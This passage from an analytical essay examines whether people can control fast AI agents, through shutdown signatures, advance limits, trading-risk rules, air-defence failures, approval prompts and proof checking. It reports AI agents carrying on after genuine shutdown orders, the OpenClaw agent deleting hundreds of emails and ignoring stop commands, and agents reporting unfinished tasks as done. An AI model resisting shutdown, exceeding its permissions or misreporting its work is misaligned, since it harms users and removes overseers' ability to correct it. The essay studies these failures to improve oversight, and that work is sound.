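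In practice, developers can let the agent check who sent a shutdown order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) did this with a digital signature and found that current models usually stop when asked. However, none did so in every kind of test, and some carried on after confirming that the order was genuine. Without the signature, the models that were best at obeying real orders also tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. A signature shows only that the sender has the key, so someone still has to decide who should hold it.

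### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent constructing a building should do when someone presses its shutdown button. If it lets go of the heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Carey and Everitt give another example, a system that runs an electricity network.

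Their condition of caution is a partial answer, since it requires the agent to work so that people can always stop it without serious harm. It also deals with an agent that makes itself so indispensable that a sensible supervisor never dares to stop it. But caution restricts what the agent may do from the start. An agent that runs an electricity network would have to keep some other means of control ready to take over at any moment, and paying for this may use up much of what the company hoped to save.

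Carey and Everitt suggest that a good shutdown would end the agent's influence on the world and return control responsibly to the user. The agent needs some time after the shutdown order to do this, and an agent reluctant to stop could use that time to finish its task. A coding agent halfway through a database update might reasonably take ten seconds to complete or reverse it. If it takes an hour and reports that it is still making things safe, a supervisor who can't follow the work won't know whether it has obeyed.

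## Control as goals and limits set in advance

A supervisor can control a fast agent by deciding in advance what it should achieve, which accounts it can use and when it must ask her. If she might not be able to tell whether it is really shutting down, she can also give it a ten-second limit beforehand. Sheridan's supervisor, who plans and teaches before the machine starts, works partly in this way, as does an officer who gives subordinates an aim and lets them choose the method.

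Baum and colleagues turn the idea into a method they call anticipatory oversight. They argue that a person who approves every action loses the benefit of having an agent, while a person who reviews only the overall results learns of some harms too late. The terms set in advance include the conditions for calling in a person, so human intervention remains part of the method.

### The professor's agenda

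Their example is the professor's email agent. A human secretary would have learned over the years what matters in a university, and the professor could ask him whether he understood why a student's request was urgent. Baum and colleagues don't think she can rely on an AI agent for either, so she has to write down reasons that a human assistant would pick up. They call the result a normative agenda and divide its contents into four kinds. The right-hand column gives examples of what she might write.

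| Part of the agenda | What it settles | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what comes first when aims conflict | Answer routine messages and arrange meetings. Students come before journalists. |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and people are off limits | Never attach a file from the manuscripts folder. |
| Considerations | The reasons to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Colleagues show me unpublished work in confidence. |
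| Escalation triggers | When the agent must ask a person or hand over to one | Ask me before declining a fourth student meeting in one week. |

The last entry is meant to catch the slow build-up of refused students. Other triggers might be uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation or high stakes. Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours, or 320 a day. If 2% of them set off a trigger, the professor gets about six questions a day, but at 20% she gets 64 and is almost back to handling her email herself.

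Baum and colleagues want the entries to work as defaults that allow exceptions. For example, the agent might normally decline unsolicited requests from the press, but it shouldn't if the journalist is an old collaborator. The professor can't list every exception, so the agent needs to know the reason behind a rule as well as the rule.

The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent keep to it. Training can make the agent responsive to it. Checks in the agent's software can block certain steps whatever the model outputs. Restricted accounts, sandboxes and monitors can limit the agent from outside that software.

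### Specification, action and inspection

The professor will not get the agenda right the first time, so Baum and colleagues describe a cycle. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, perhaps testing it on simulated email first. The agent then acts under it. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round.

Inspecting the agent's decisions can show her commitments she didn't know she had. She may never have written that students come first, but realise that she expects it when she sees that the agent refused supervision meetings for a week. She can also find cases that the agenda didn't cover, where the agent had to choose. Inspection also gives other people, such as a student the agent turned away, a chance to object.

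The professor might check some actions during the day, review patterns every month, and rewrite the whole agenda when she changes jobs. For this to work, the records must be accurate, and short and clear enough for her to read. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Her changes must also take effect before the agent's next run, so a system that needed retraining after every revision would be too slow.

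### Four kinds of failure

When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues ask where in the cycle it happened, because that helps show who has to answer for it.

- Specification failure: the professor left something important out of the agenda, such as the priority of students. She has to answer for this.
- Translation failure: the system couldn't turn the agenda into something the agent could use. It might reduce "confidential until published" to a ban on the word "draft". The agent's provider has to answer.
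- Compliance failure: the agenda was clear and the system could represent it, but the agent forwarded the manuscript anyway. This is also the provider's failure.
- Inspection failure: nobody compared the agent's actions with the agenda. The professor has to answer if she skipped the job, and the provider if it gave her records that no one could read.

The PocketOS deletion involved at least two of these failures. The agent ignored the purpose of its instructions, which looks like a compliance failure. PocketOS also left a powerful token where the agent could find it and set no boundary on using it, which looks like a specification failure. The scheme has no obvious category for Railway's role, although a limit on Railway's side could have stopped the command.

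### Answering for harm without fault

Suppose the professor wrote a good agenda and inspected the results carefully, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues say she is answerable for the leak even though she is not to blame. They call this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from the legal term for offences a person can commit without intention or negligence.

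Being answerable means owing an explanation to people with a legitimate claim to one, such as the colleague whose draft leaked. The professor might justify what happened by showing that the agent acted correctly. She might instead offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. She could also reply that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If she has no good answer, she may also be to blame.

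The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. The professor had no such opportunity because she could not foresee the leak, so his view implies that she owes no answer here. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. Writing and revising the agenda was one way to take such precautions.

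Kiener's reply is convincing for a duty to explain, which is only a small burden on an innocent person. It would be harder to accept if she also had to pay compensation, as the custodian of a thing does in French law, but Baum and colleagues leave open whether she must. They also hold that the professor and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so neither becomes less answerable by blaming the other.

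### Setting goals and achieving them

An agenda matters to the professor because she wants certain results. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control in terms of such results, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be ones that would come about anyway, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. A lottery winner who wanted to win wasn't in control either, because he could not win reliably.

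This definition concerns a person's control over what she cares about, whereas most definitions used for AI concern control over a machine. She can therefore be in control without directing each of the agent's actions. A delivery company doesn't steer its drivers' trucks, but it is in control of its deliveries if the parcels reliably arrive on time. It could be in control of its deliveries without being in control of a smaller goal, such as which route each driver takes.

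Chin and colleagues think control in this sense has four parts:

- Goal-setting: the person can set goals, and can change or abandon them later.
- A working control loop: something senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes, then senses the result.
- Requisite variety: the system has enough different responses, and enough power and speed, to deal with what the environment throws at it.
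- Aligned sub-goals: the parts of the system pursue aims that serve the main goal, at least where their work overlaps.

The professor has to do the first of these, but the agent can run most of the loop for her. The definition therefore suits fast agents, because it doesn't require a human to sense or intervene at the agent's speed. It still requires more than a good outcome. The agent that keeps every secret regardless of what she wants would not give her control, because she could not have it release a manuscript.

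People can also lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check. The judges can still give orders but can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts.

### Sixty-four disturbances and four responses

The third part comes from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control in machines, living things and organisations. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets the minimum number of responses a controller needs.

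Suppose 64 kinds of problem can arise with the professor's email, and each calls for a different response. She can only approve, refuse, pause or stop. Imagine a table with a row for each problem, a column for each of her four responses, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The same response to two different problems leads to two different outcomes, so no outcome appears twice in a column, and each can appear at most four times in the table. Each of the 64 problems leads to one outcome once she responds, so even if she always picks the best response, there will be at least 64 ÷ 4 = 16 kinds of outcome.

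In general, with r kinds of disturbance and c responses, the number of outcomes is at least r/c, as *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety* explains. If V stands for variety, measured as a logarithm, the law becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In base-2 logarithms, the professor's case is 6 − 2 = 4, so the minimum is 2⁴, or 16, kinds of outcome. She would need 64 responses to hold the outcome to the single kind she wants. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response. A test environment with no connection to live data is a buffer, because mistakes there do not harm customers. A buffer of 2 on the same scale would cut the minimum from 16 kinds of outcome to four.

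Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss good options. The arithmetic does assume that each disturbance needs its own response, and advance limits are useful largely because this is often false. If the agent's account can't open the manuscripts folder, that one limit keeps the files private whether the agent misunderstood a request, was tricked or pursued an aim of its own, and nobody has to work out which of these happened.

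Managing the professor's correspondence is harder than preventing a leak, because many messages need different replies and the agent has to supply the variety she lacks. Chin and colleagues point out that rules meant to keep a helper's goals in line with its employer's often reduce its ability to handle surprises. They distinguish what a system could do from what it will do under its rules. A heater that its owners never allow to run at full power may be unable to cope with a blizzard it was built for. Similarly, an agent that is forbidden to reply to the press will offend the old collaborator.

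### The market access rule

American securities law has defined control of fast automated trading this way since 2010. Some brokers had been giving customers what traders called naked access, which let a customer's computer send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity. The broker was legally responsible for the orders but might not know about them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, thought that checking trades afterward was too late. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

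The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject any order that would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance. The controls must also reject orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. As a backup, staff must receive reports immediately after each trade. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

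These limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker is in control if it sets the limits and the customer can't loosen them. Nobody at the broker has to approve each order or understand the customer's strategy. The software applies the limits before each order goes out, so they still apply when orders come faster.

Brokers may buy the software from a vendor, but according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, they must keep exclusive control of it and can't just accept the vendor's word that it works. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that fell short, either because they didn't understand how their vendors' controls worked or because they let a trading venue set the limits for them. PocketOS was in a similar position with Railway's tokens.

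The rule is easier to apply to trading than it would be to most agents' work, because every order has a price and a quantity, so software can total the orders. A deployer could cap an agent's spending, the number of files it deletes in an hour or the number of strangers it emails, but there is no similar total to cap when an agent reveals things it was told in confidence.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

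Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software went wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail, though Knight neither admitted nor denied that account.

In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that had once switched it on. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count of this and had not retested the function.

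When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. From about 8 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off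 the old function on those servers too.

Knight already had a suitable limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions were collecting, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in the first second. An automatic stop at that figure would have blocked further orders before anyone could have reacted. It might also have occasionally halted legitimate trading, since the account held positions from several sources, but that would have cost much less than the unwanted trades did.

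Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What nobody thought to forbid

Knight's technicians did not foresee that a function abandoned nine years earlier would start sending orders. No agenda will list every such danger, and after an accident people tend to guard against a repeat of it. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after an exercise. The SEC found that Knight changed the system involved but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

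Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is always incomplete. They ask only that the professor write down what she can and improve it through the cycle, with triggers for situations that are new or uncertain. This works well for harms that build up slowly, like the refused student meetings, but poorly for a harm that is complete in the first run, because inspection comes too late to prevent it. A trigger for new situations also fails if the agent is wrongly sure that a new situation is familiar.

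A cap on total losses doesn't have this problem, because it limits losses whatever their cause. A deployer could use hard caps for the worst outcomes and leave the agenda to guide everything else. Some disturbances will still get past both. Chin and colleagues say that no system has a response for every possible disturbance, so no one ever has absolute control.

### Keeping the letter and missing the purpose

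The professor's rule against attaching files from the manuscripts folder has a loophole. An agent trying to be helpful could follow the rule exactly and still leak the work by pasting the main results into the body of an email.

Baum and colleagues address this by including considerations in the agenda. If the agent knows that colleagues shared the work in confidence, it has a reason not to paste the results either. But the agent must understand that reason and act on it, so the professor is again relying on its training, as she would with an agent that accepts correction. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and others, in which language models handled tidy moral examples well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details in cluttered ones. Newer models may do better, but inboxes are among the most cluttered real cases.

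She could close the loophole with a hard limit that denies the agent any access to unpublished work. The agent could not then help her with much of her correspondence, because her colleagues write to her about that work.

### Control on paper

Before August 2012, Knight had a limit on the account, written procedures for reviewing its controls and a certificate signed by its chief executive. The certificate said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said Knight's controls complied. The chief executive hadn't noticed the difference. Anyone reading these documents could have thought Knight was in control of its trading.

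Baum and colleagues recognise that an agenda can create the same illusion, since an organisation could write a good one, hold regular inspections and change nothing about what its agents do. They argue that their method makes the illusion easier to spot, though they admit it doesn't prevent it. A serious agenda gives reasons, while one written for show tends to be a flat list of rules. Serious inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The person the agent acts for also remains answerable, even if she completed all the formalities.

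Trying out the limits would be more reliable than reading the documents. The professor could use the test for tracking by changing one entry in her agenda and rerunning the agent. Knight could have sent its system fake orders worth $3 million to see whether the $2 million limit stopped them.

The method also takes a lot of work. Baum and colleagues warn that it will fail in practice unless the person in charge has good tools and enough time to read the records and revise the agenda. They think the evidence suggests that current agents don't yet meet the method's technical conditions. They say that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those conditions, the deployer should wait to deploy it until they are met.

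## Can a supervisor who is slower than the agent still intervene?

Limits set in advance can't cover everything, so most definitions of control also call for a person who can step in when an agent does something nobody planned for. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if someone supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, goes further in *Patriot Wars* and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

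Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, thinks people can control work they can't follow in detail. An experienced project manager, for example, notices when something starts to seem wrong. On this view, designers should slow down the harmful steps, make them reversible, or hold them for approval, so that the supervisor only has to keep up with those steps.

Both camps accept that nobody can check every step at an agent's speed. They disagree about whether designers can identify the harmful steps, and whether having the agent stop for a person helps.

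### Eighty actions late

A supervisor who is slower than the agent can still intervene if she can notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent.

Suppose an agent takes 2 actions a second and its supervisor has a stopping time of 40 seconds. She is then 80 actions late. If 1 action in 200 is irreversible, the chance that all 80 are reversible is 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of at least one irreversible action before she stops the agent. In general, with n agents each taking r actions a second, a stopping time of t seconds and a share p of irreversible actions, the chance is:

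1 − (1 − p)^(n × r × t)

| Stopping time | 1 agent | 5 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 40 seconds | 33% | 87% | Over 99.99% |

If the supervisor has 50 agents and takes 40 seconds to stop them, she should expect about 20 irreversible actions in that time. This assumes that all 50 have gone wrong together, perhaps because they share a bad instruction. If only one has, the chance of an irreversible action before she stops it stays at 33%, provided she can tell which agent it is.

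The 40 seconds and the even spread of irreversible actions are both assumptions. An agent that edits files may go for hours without an irreversible action, while almost everything an invoicing agent does may be irreversible. Many irreversible actions are also harmless, such as sending a polite email. But 1 in 200 is lower than the 0.8% that Anthropic found, which would raise the 33% to 47%.

### Holding only the irreversible actions

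Now suppose the agent runs freely but waits for approval before each irreversible action. If 0.5% of its 7,200 actions an hour are irreversible, the supervisor gets 36 requests an hour, or one every 100 seconds. At 40 seconds each, they take up 24 minutes of the hour. Two agents would take 48 minutes, and three would take 72, more than she has. Five agents would send her 180 requests an hour, the pace at which operators of Israel's Lavender system could approve targets. Fifty would send 1,800, enough work for 20 supervisors.

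Holding actions for approval therefore works at these rates when one person supervises one or two agents. If she supervised 50 agents and spent half her time on approvals, only about 1 action in 8,000 could require her approval. To reach that rate, the deployer would have to make 39 out of every 40 irreversible actions reversible.

Software can give a slow supervisor time to intervene by moving deleted files to a bin and delaying outgoing email for ten minutes. With an undo period like Railway's 48 hours, a supervisor can be 80 actions late and it hardly matters, as long as somebody notices the damage within that time.

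The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it misses one in ten, three or four an hour go through without anyone seeing them.

### How long drivers take

Driving research has the most detailed measurements of people taking over from machines. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

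Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from another set of 1,143 cases, reported by four manufacturers. The slowest drivers need much longer than the rest, which an average doesn't show. A very early request to take over doesn't necessarily help them, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need in the particular situation and add a buffer.

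Some cars allow far less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations they could not handle. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left its lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, which is too little time for almost any driver to respond.

A driver who has taken over may still be in danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary journeys. The cars had driver-assistance systems that the driver must supervise throughout. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time left until impact fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the five seconds before. When the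 driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

This means that stopping time has to include the time a correction takes to work, because a car that is closing a gap keeps closing it until the brakes take effect. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the drivers made things worse.

Supervising an AI agent is harder than driving in one respect, because a driver who looks up can see the road, while the supervisor of a coding agent has to read what it has been doing. Compared with the driving studies that found the slowest responses, 40 seconds to notice, read and stop the agent doesn't seem excessive. But most agents, unlike a car in traffic, can safely pause while the supervisor reads.

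### The Patriot shootings

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Hawley, these were two of only 11 engagements.

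The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado on 22 March had mistaken it for a radar-homing missile. Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament by a British defence minister, lists the failure of the aircraft's friend-or-foe identification among the contributing causes. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

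A minute is longer than the 40 seconds in the calculation above. The crew could have held their fire, but they had little reason to think the computer was wrong.

After the first shooting, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready also allowed it to fire. An interceptor launched, searched for the missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it.

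The hold failed because one order both prepared the weapon and approved the shot. Designers of approval steps for AI agents could make the same mistake, for example with a "continue" button that both resumes a paused agent and releases every action in its queue.

The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get authorisation in time, so this stricter rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat.

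### What the operators could really do

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses public sources to catalogue 28 air-defence systems and study five disasters closely. Two are the Patriot shootings, and the other three are the downings of airliners by an American warship in 1988, over Ukraine in 2014 and by Iranian forces in 2020. The Iranian operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. His request for authorisation to fire didn't get through, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic.

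Bode and Watts conclude that such operators often have a veto in name only. They have seconds to use it, don't know how the machine classifies targets, and have lost track of the wider situation because the machine now does most of the work. To have meaningful control, they would have to understand the system and the situation, and be able to question the system's output as well as abort an attack. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) extends the argument to loitering munitions and software that recommends targets.

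Bode and Watts chose disasters as their cases, so their study can't show how often operators stop a bad shot. Speed may not be the main cause of those disasters. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts much of the blame on procurement officials and contractors, whose software choices made the operators likely to fail. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's handling of the Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, and notes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways.

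If these explanations are right, armies could recover some control through better design and training, without slowing the weapon. Hawley wants much harder training, but he doubts it would be enough, because he thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine and stepping in. He also accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to supervise every shot.

### The tasks automation leaves to people

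*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why supervisors struggle. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Much of that work is watching for rare faults, which nobody can do attentively for long. The person must also take over in an emergency, using skills that fade once the machine does the everyday work. Designers often install the machine because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions.

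The Patriot crews were in this position. After the shootings, an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reports that the Army had cut its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, as it came to rely on automatic mode. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado.

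Automation bias makes checking harder still. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better.

Telling supervisors to be more suspicious only partly solves the problem, because they can also doubt a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* disregarded correct readings from their own instruments and shot down an Iranian airliner. A supervisor has to know when to doubt the machine, but she learns this by seeing its mistakes and gets little practice if it rarely makes any.

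### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate proves little by itself, because most commands are safe to approve.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands.

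The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the result while it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. Even so, people three times as careful would have approved more than half of the dangerous commands. Willison, who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant requests wear users down, but points out that the automated check still misses 11%.

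The supervisor who gets 36 requests an hour would reach her fiftieth after about 83 minutes. If she then did no better than the testers, she would stop only one dangerous action in 20, even though the software had held every one for her to review.

People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read the plans. Some no doubt reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

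Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the instructions it sends directly to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### What interruptions show

Most users who interrupted Claude Code in Anthropic's February study were steering it, which requires less speed than an emergency stop. The study sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done so. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, but this does not show that a supervisor can step in fast enough to prevent damage. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds,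 so a supervisor who took 40 seconds to react would have stopped it just before it finished.

People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public API, they were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex.

The agent makes up for some of the supervisor's slowness by stopping to ask questions and waiting for the answers. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

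### The inbox that kept shrinking

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email. It had handled a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking.

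Yue repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop, but it did not. She then ran to the Mac mini hosting it, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her message telling the agent that she could not stop it until she had killed every process on the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

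According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue believes the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent's software condenses earlier text to make room for more. Her requirement for approval apparently existed only in that text. If the mail server had refused deletions without her approval, the rule would have survived compaction.

She noticed and understood the problem while there were still emails to save, but she had no stop command that worked from where she was. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but she first had to run across her home or office to do it. If the mail server had allowed only ten deletions a minute, she would have lost at most 20 emails during a two-minute delay. If it had kept deleted messages for a month, she wouldn't have needed to hurry, because she could have restored them.

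### Measuring both times

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to measure, for the same type of task, how long it takes to stop the agent and how long it takes for harm to become irreversible. The cases so far include only some of these measurements.

| Case | Time available | Time the person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test cars leaving their lane | About 0.5 seconds after the warning | 2.72 seconds on average, from other studies |
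| Patriot crew and the Tornado | About 1 minute | Unknown, since they saw no reason to hold fire |
| Iranian air-defence operator | About 10 seconds | Unknown |
| Deletion through Railway's API | None that a customer could count on in April 2026, 48 hours since | Unknown |
| Yue's inbox | Unknown, and different for each email | At least as long as the run to her computer |

A deployer could measure both figures for its own agents. It could plant faults at random moments in ordinary work and time how long supervisors take, from the first visible sign of a fault until the agent and any helpers it has started have stopped. Some of the faults should come in the third hour of a shift, because the people in Anthropic's experiment performed worse as they went on. The deployer could also let the same faults run in a separate copy of the system and record when the damage becomes permanent.

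The test should also record whether supervisors stopped the right thing. Knight Capital's staff had about 45 minutes to stop their malfunctioning trading software, and one of their attempted fixes made the problem worse.

The slowest supervisors matter more than the average when deciding how long to delay an agent's actions. Suppose nine out of ten supervisors can stop a payment agent within 40 seconds, but the tenth takes three minutes. Delaying each payment by one minute gives nine of them time to act, and a delay of a little over three minutes gives all ten time. Most businesses could accept the longer delay. An air-defence crew can't wait that long to respond to a ballistic missile, so people have to make most of their decisions about the defence system before they switch it to automatic.

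## Can a supervisor control work they do not understand?

More time helps a supervisor only if she can tell good work from bad. Suppose Ines, a hospital pharmacist, asks an AI agent to write a program that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight and kidney function. Nobody will use the program until she approves it, and she can take a month to decide. But she can't read code, so studying it for a month may teach her nothing.

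A supervisor can test a program that calculates patients' doses by working out some of the doses herself. But if the program gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, it will pass a test of 50 patients about 95% of the time. She would have to work out about 3,000 doses to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

### Experts nobody could follow

Ines couldn't have read a human programmer's code either. People who think control doesn't require understanding say it has always been normal to supervise work one doesn't understand. Hospital managers control surgeons, as the UK Supreme Court noted, and shareholders who can't read a balance sheet rely on auditors. Both groups judge experts by results, tests and other experts' reports.

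Sceptics reply that this worked because of who the other experts were. A human auditor knows roughly what her clients care about without being told, did not write the accounts she checks, and can lose her licence for approving false ones. An AI reviewer has no licence to lose, and it may have learned from much the same text as the agent it reviews.

According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a second checker adds reliability only if it fails independently of the first, and a coding model and a reviewing model from the same family do not fail independently. Without an outside specification of what the code should do, a reviewer also can only compare the code with itself.

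Human auditors aren't fully independent either, since they study the same textbooks and their clients pay them. A checker also doesn't have to be human or answerable to deserve trust. Mathematicians, for example, increasingly rely on software to check proofs.

### Thirteen million lines of proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Someone writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics.

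When a proof checker verifies a proof, the competence and motives of whoever wrote it make no difference. Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

Mathematicians were checking proofs they didn't fully understand before AI could write proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about one of his proofs, challenged others to put it into a form a computer could check. The team that did so verified the proof without fully understanding it.

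Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a much larger case. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long, so someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard didn't have to read the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he describes running it through Lean instead. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to one with 96 processor cores.

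### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean's kernel can't check whether a statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is true but weaker than the one people wanted is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

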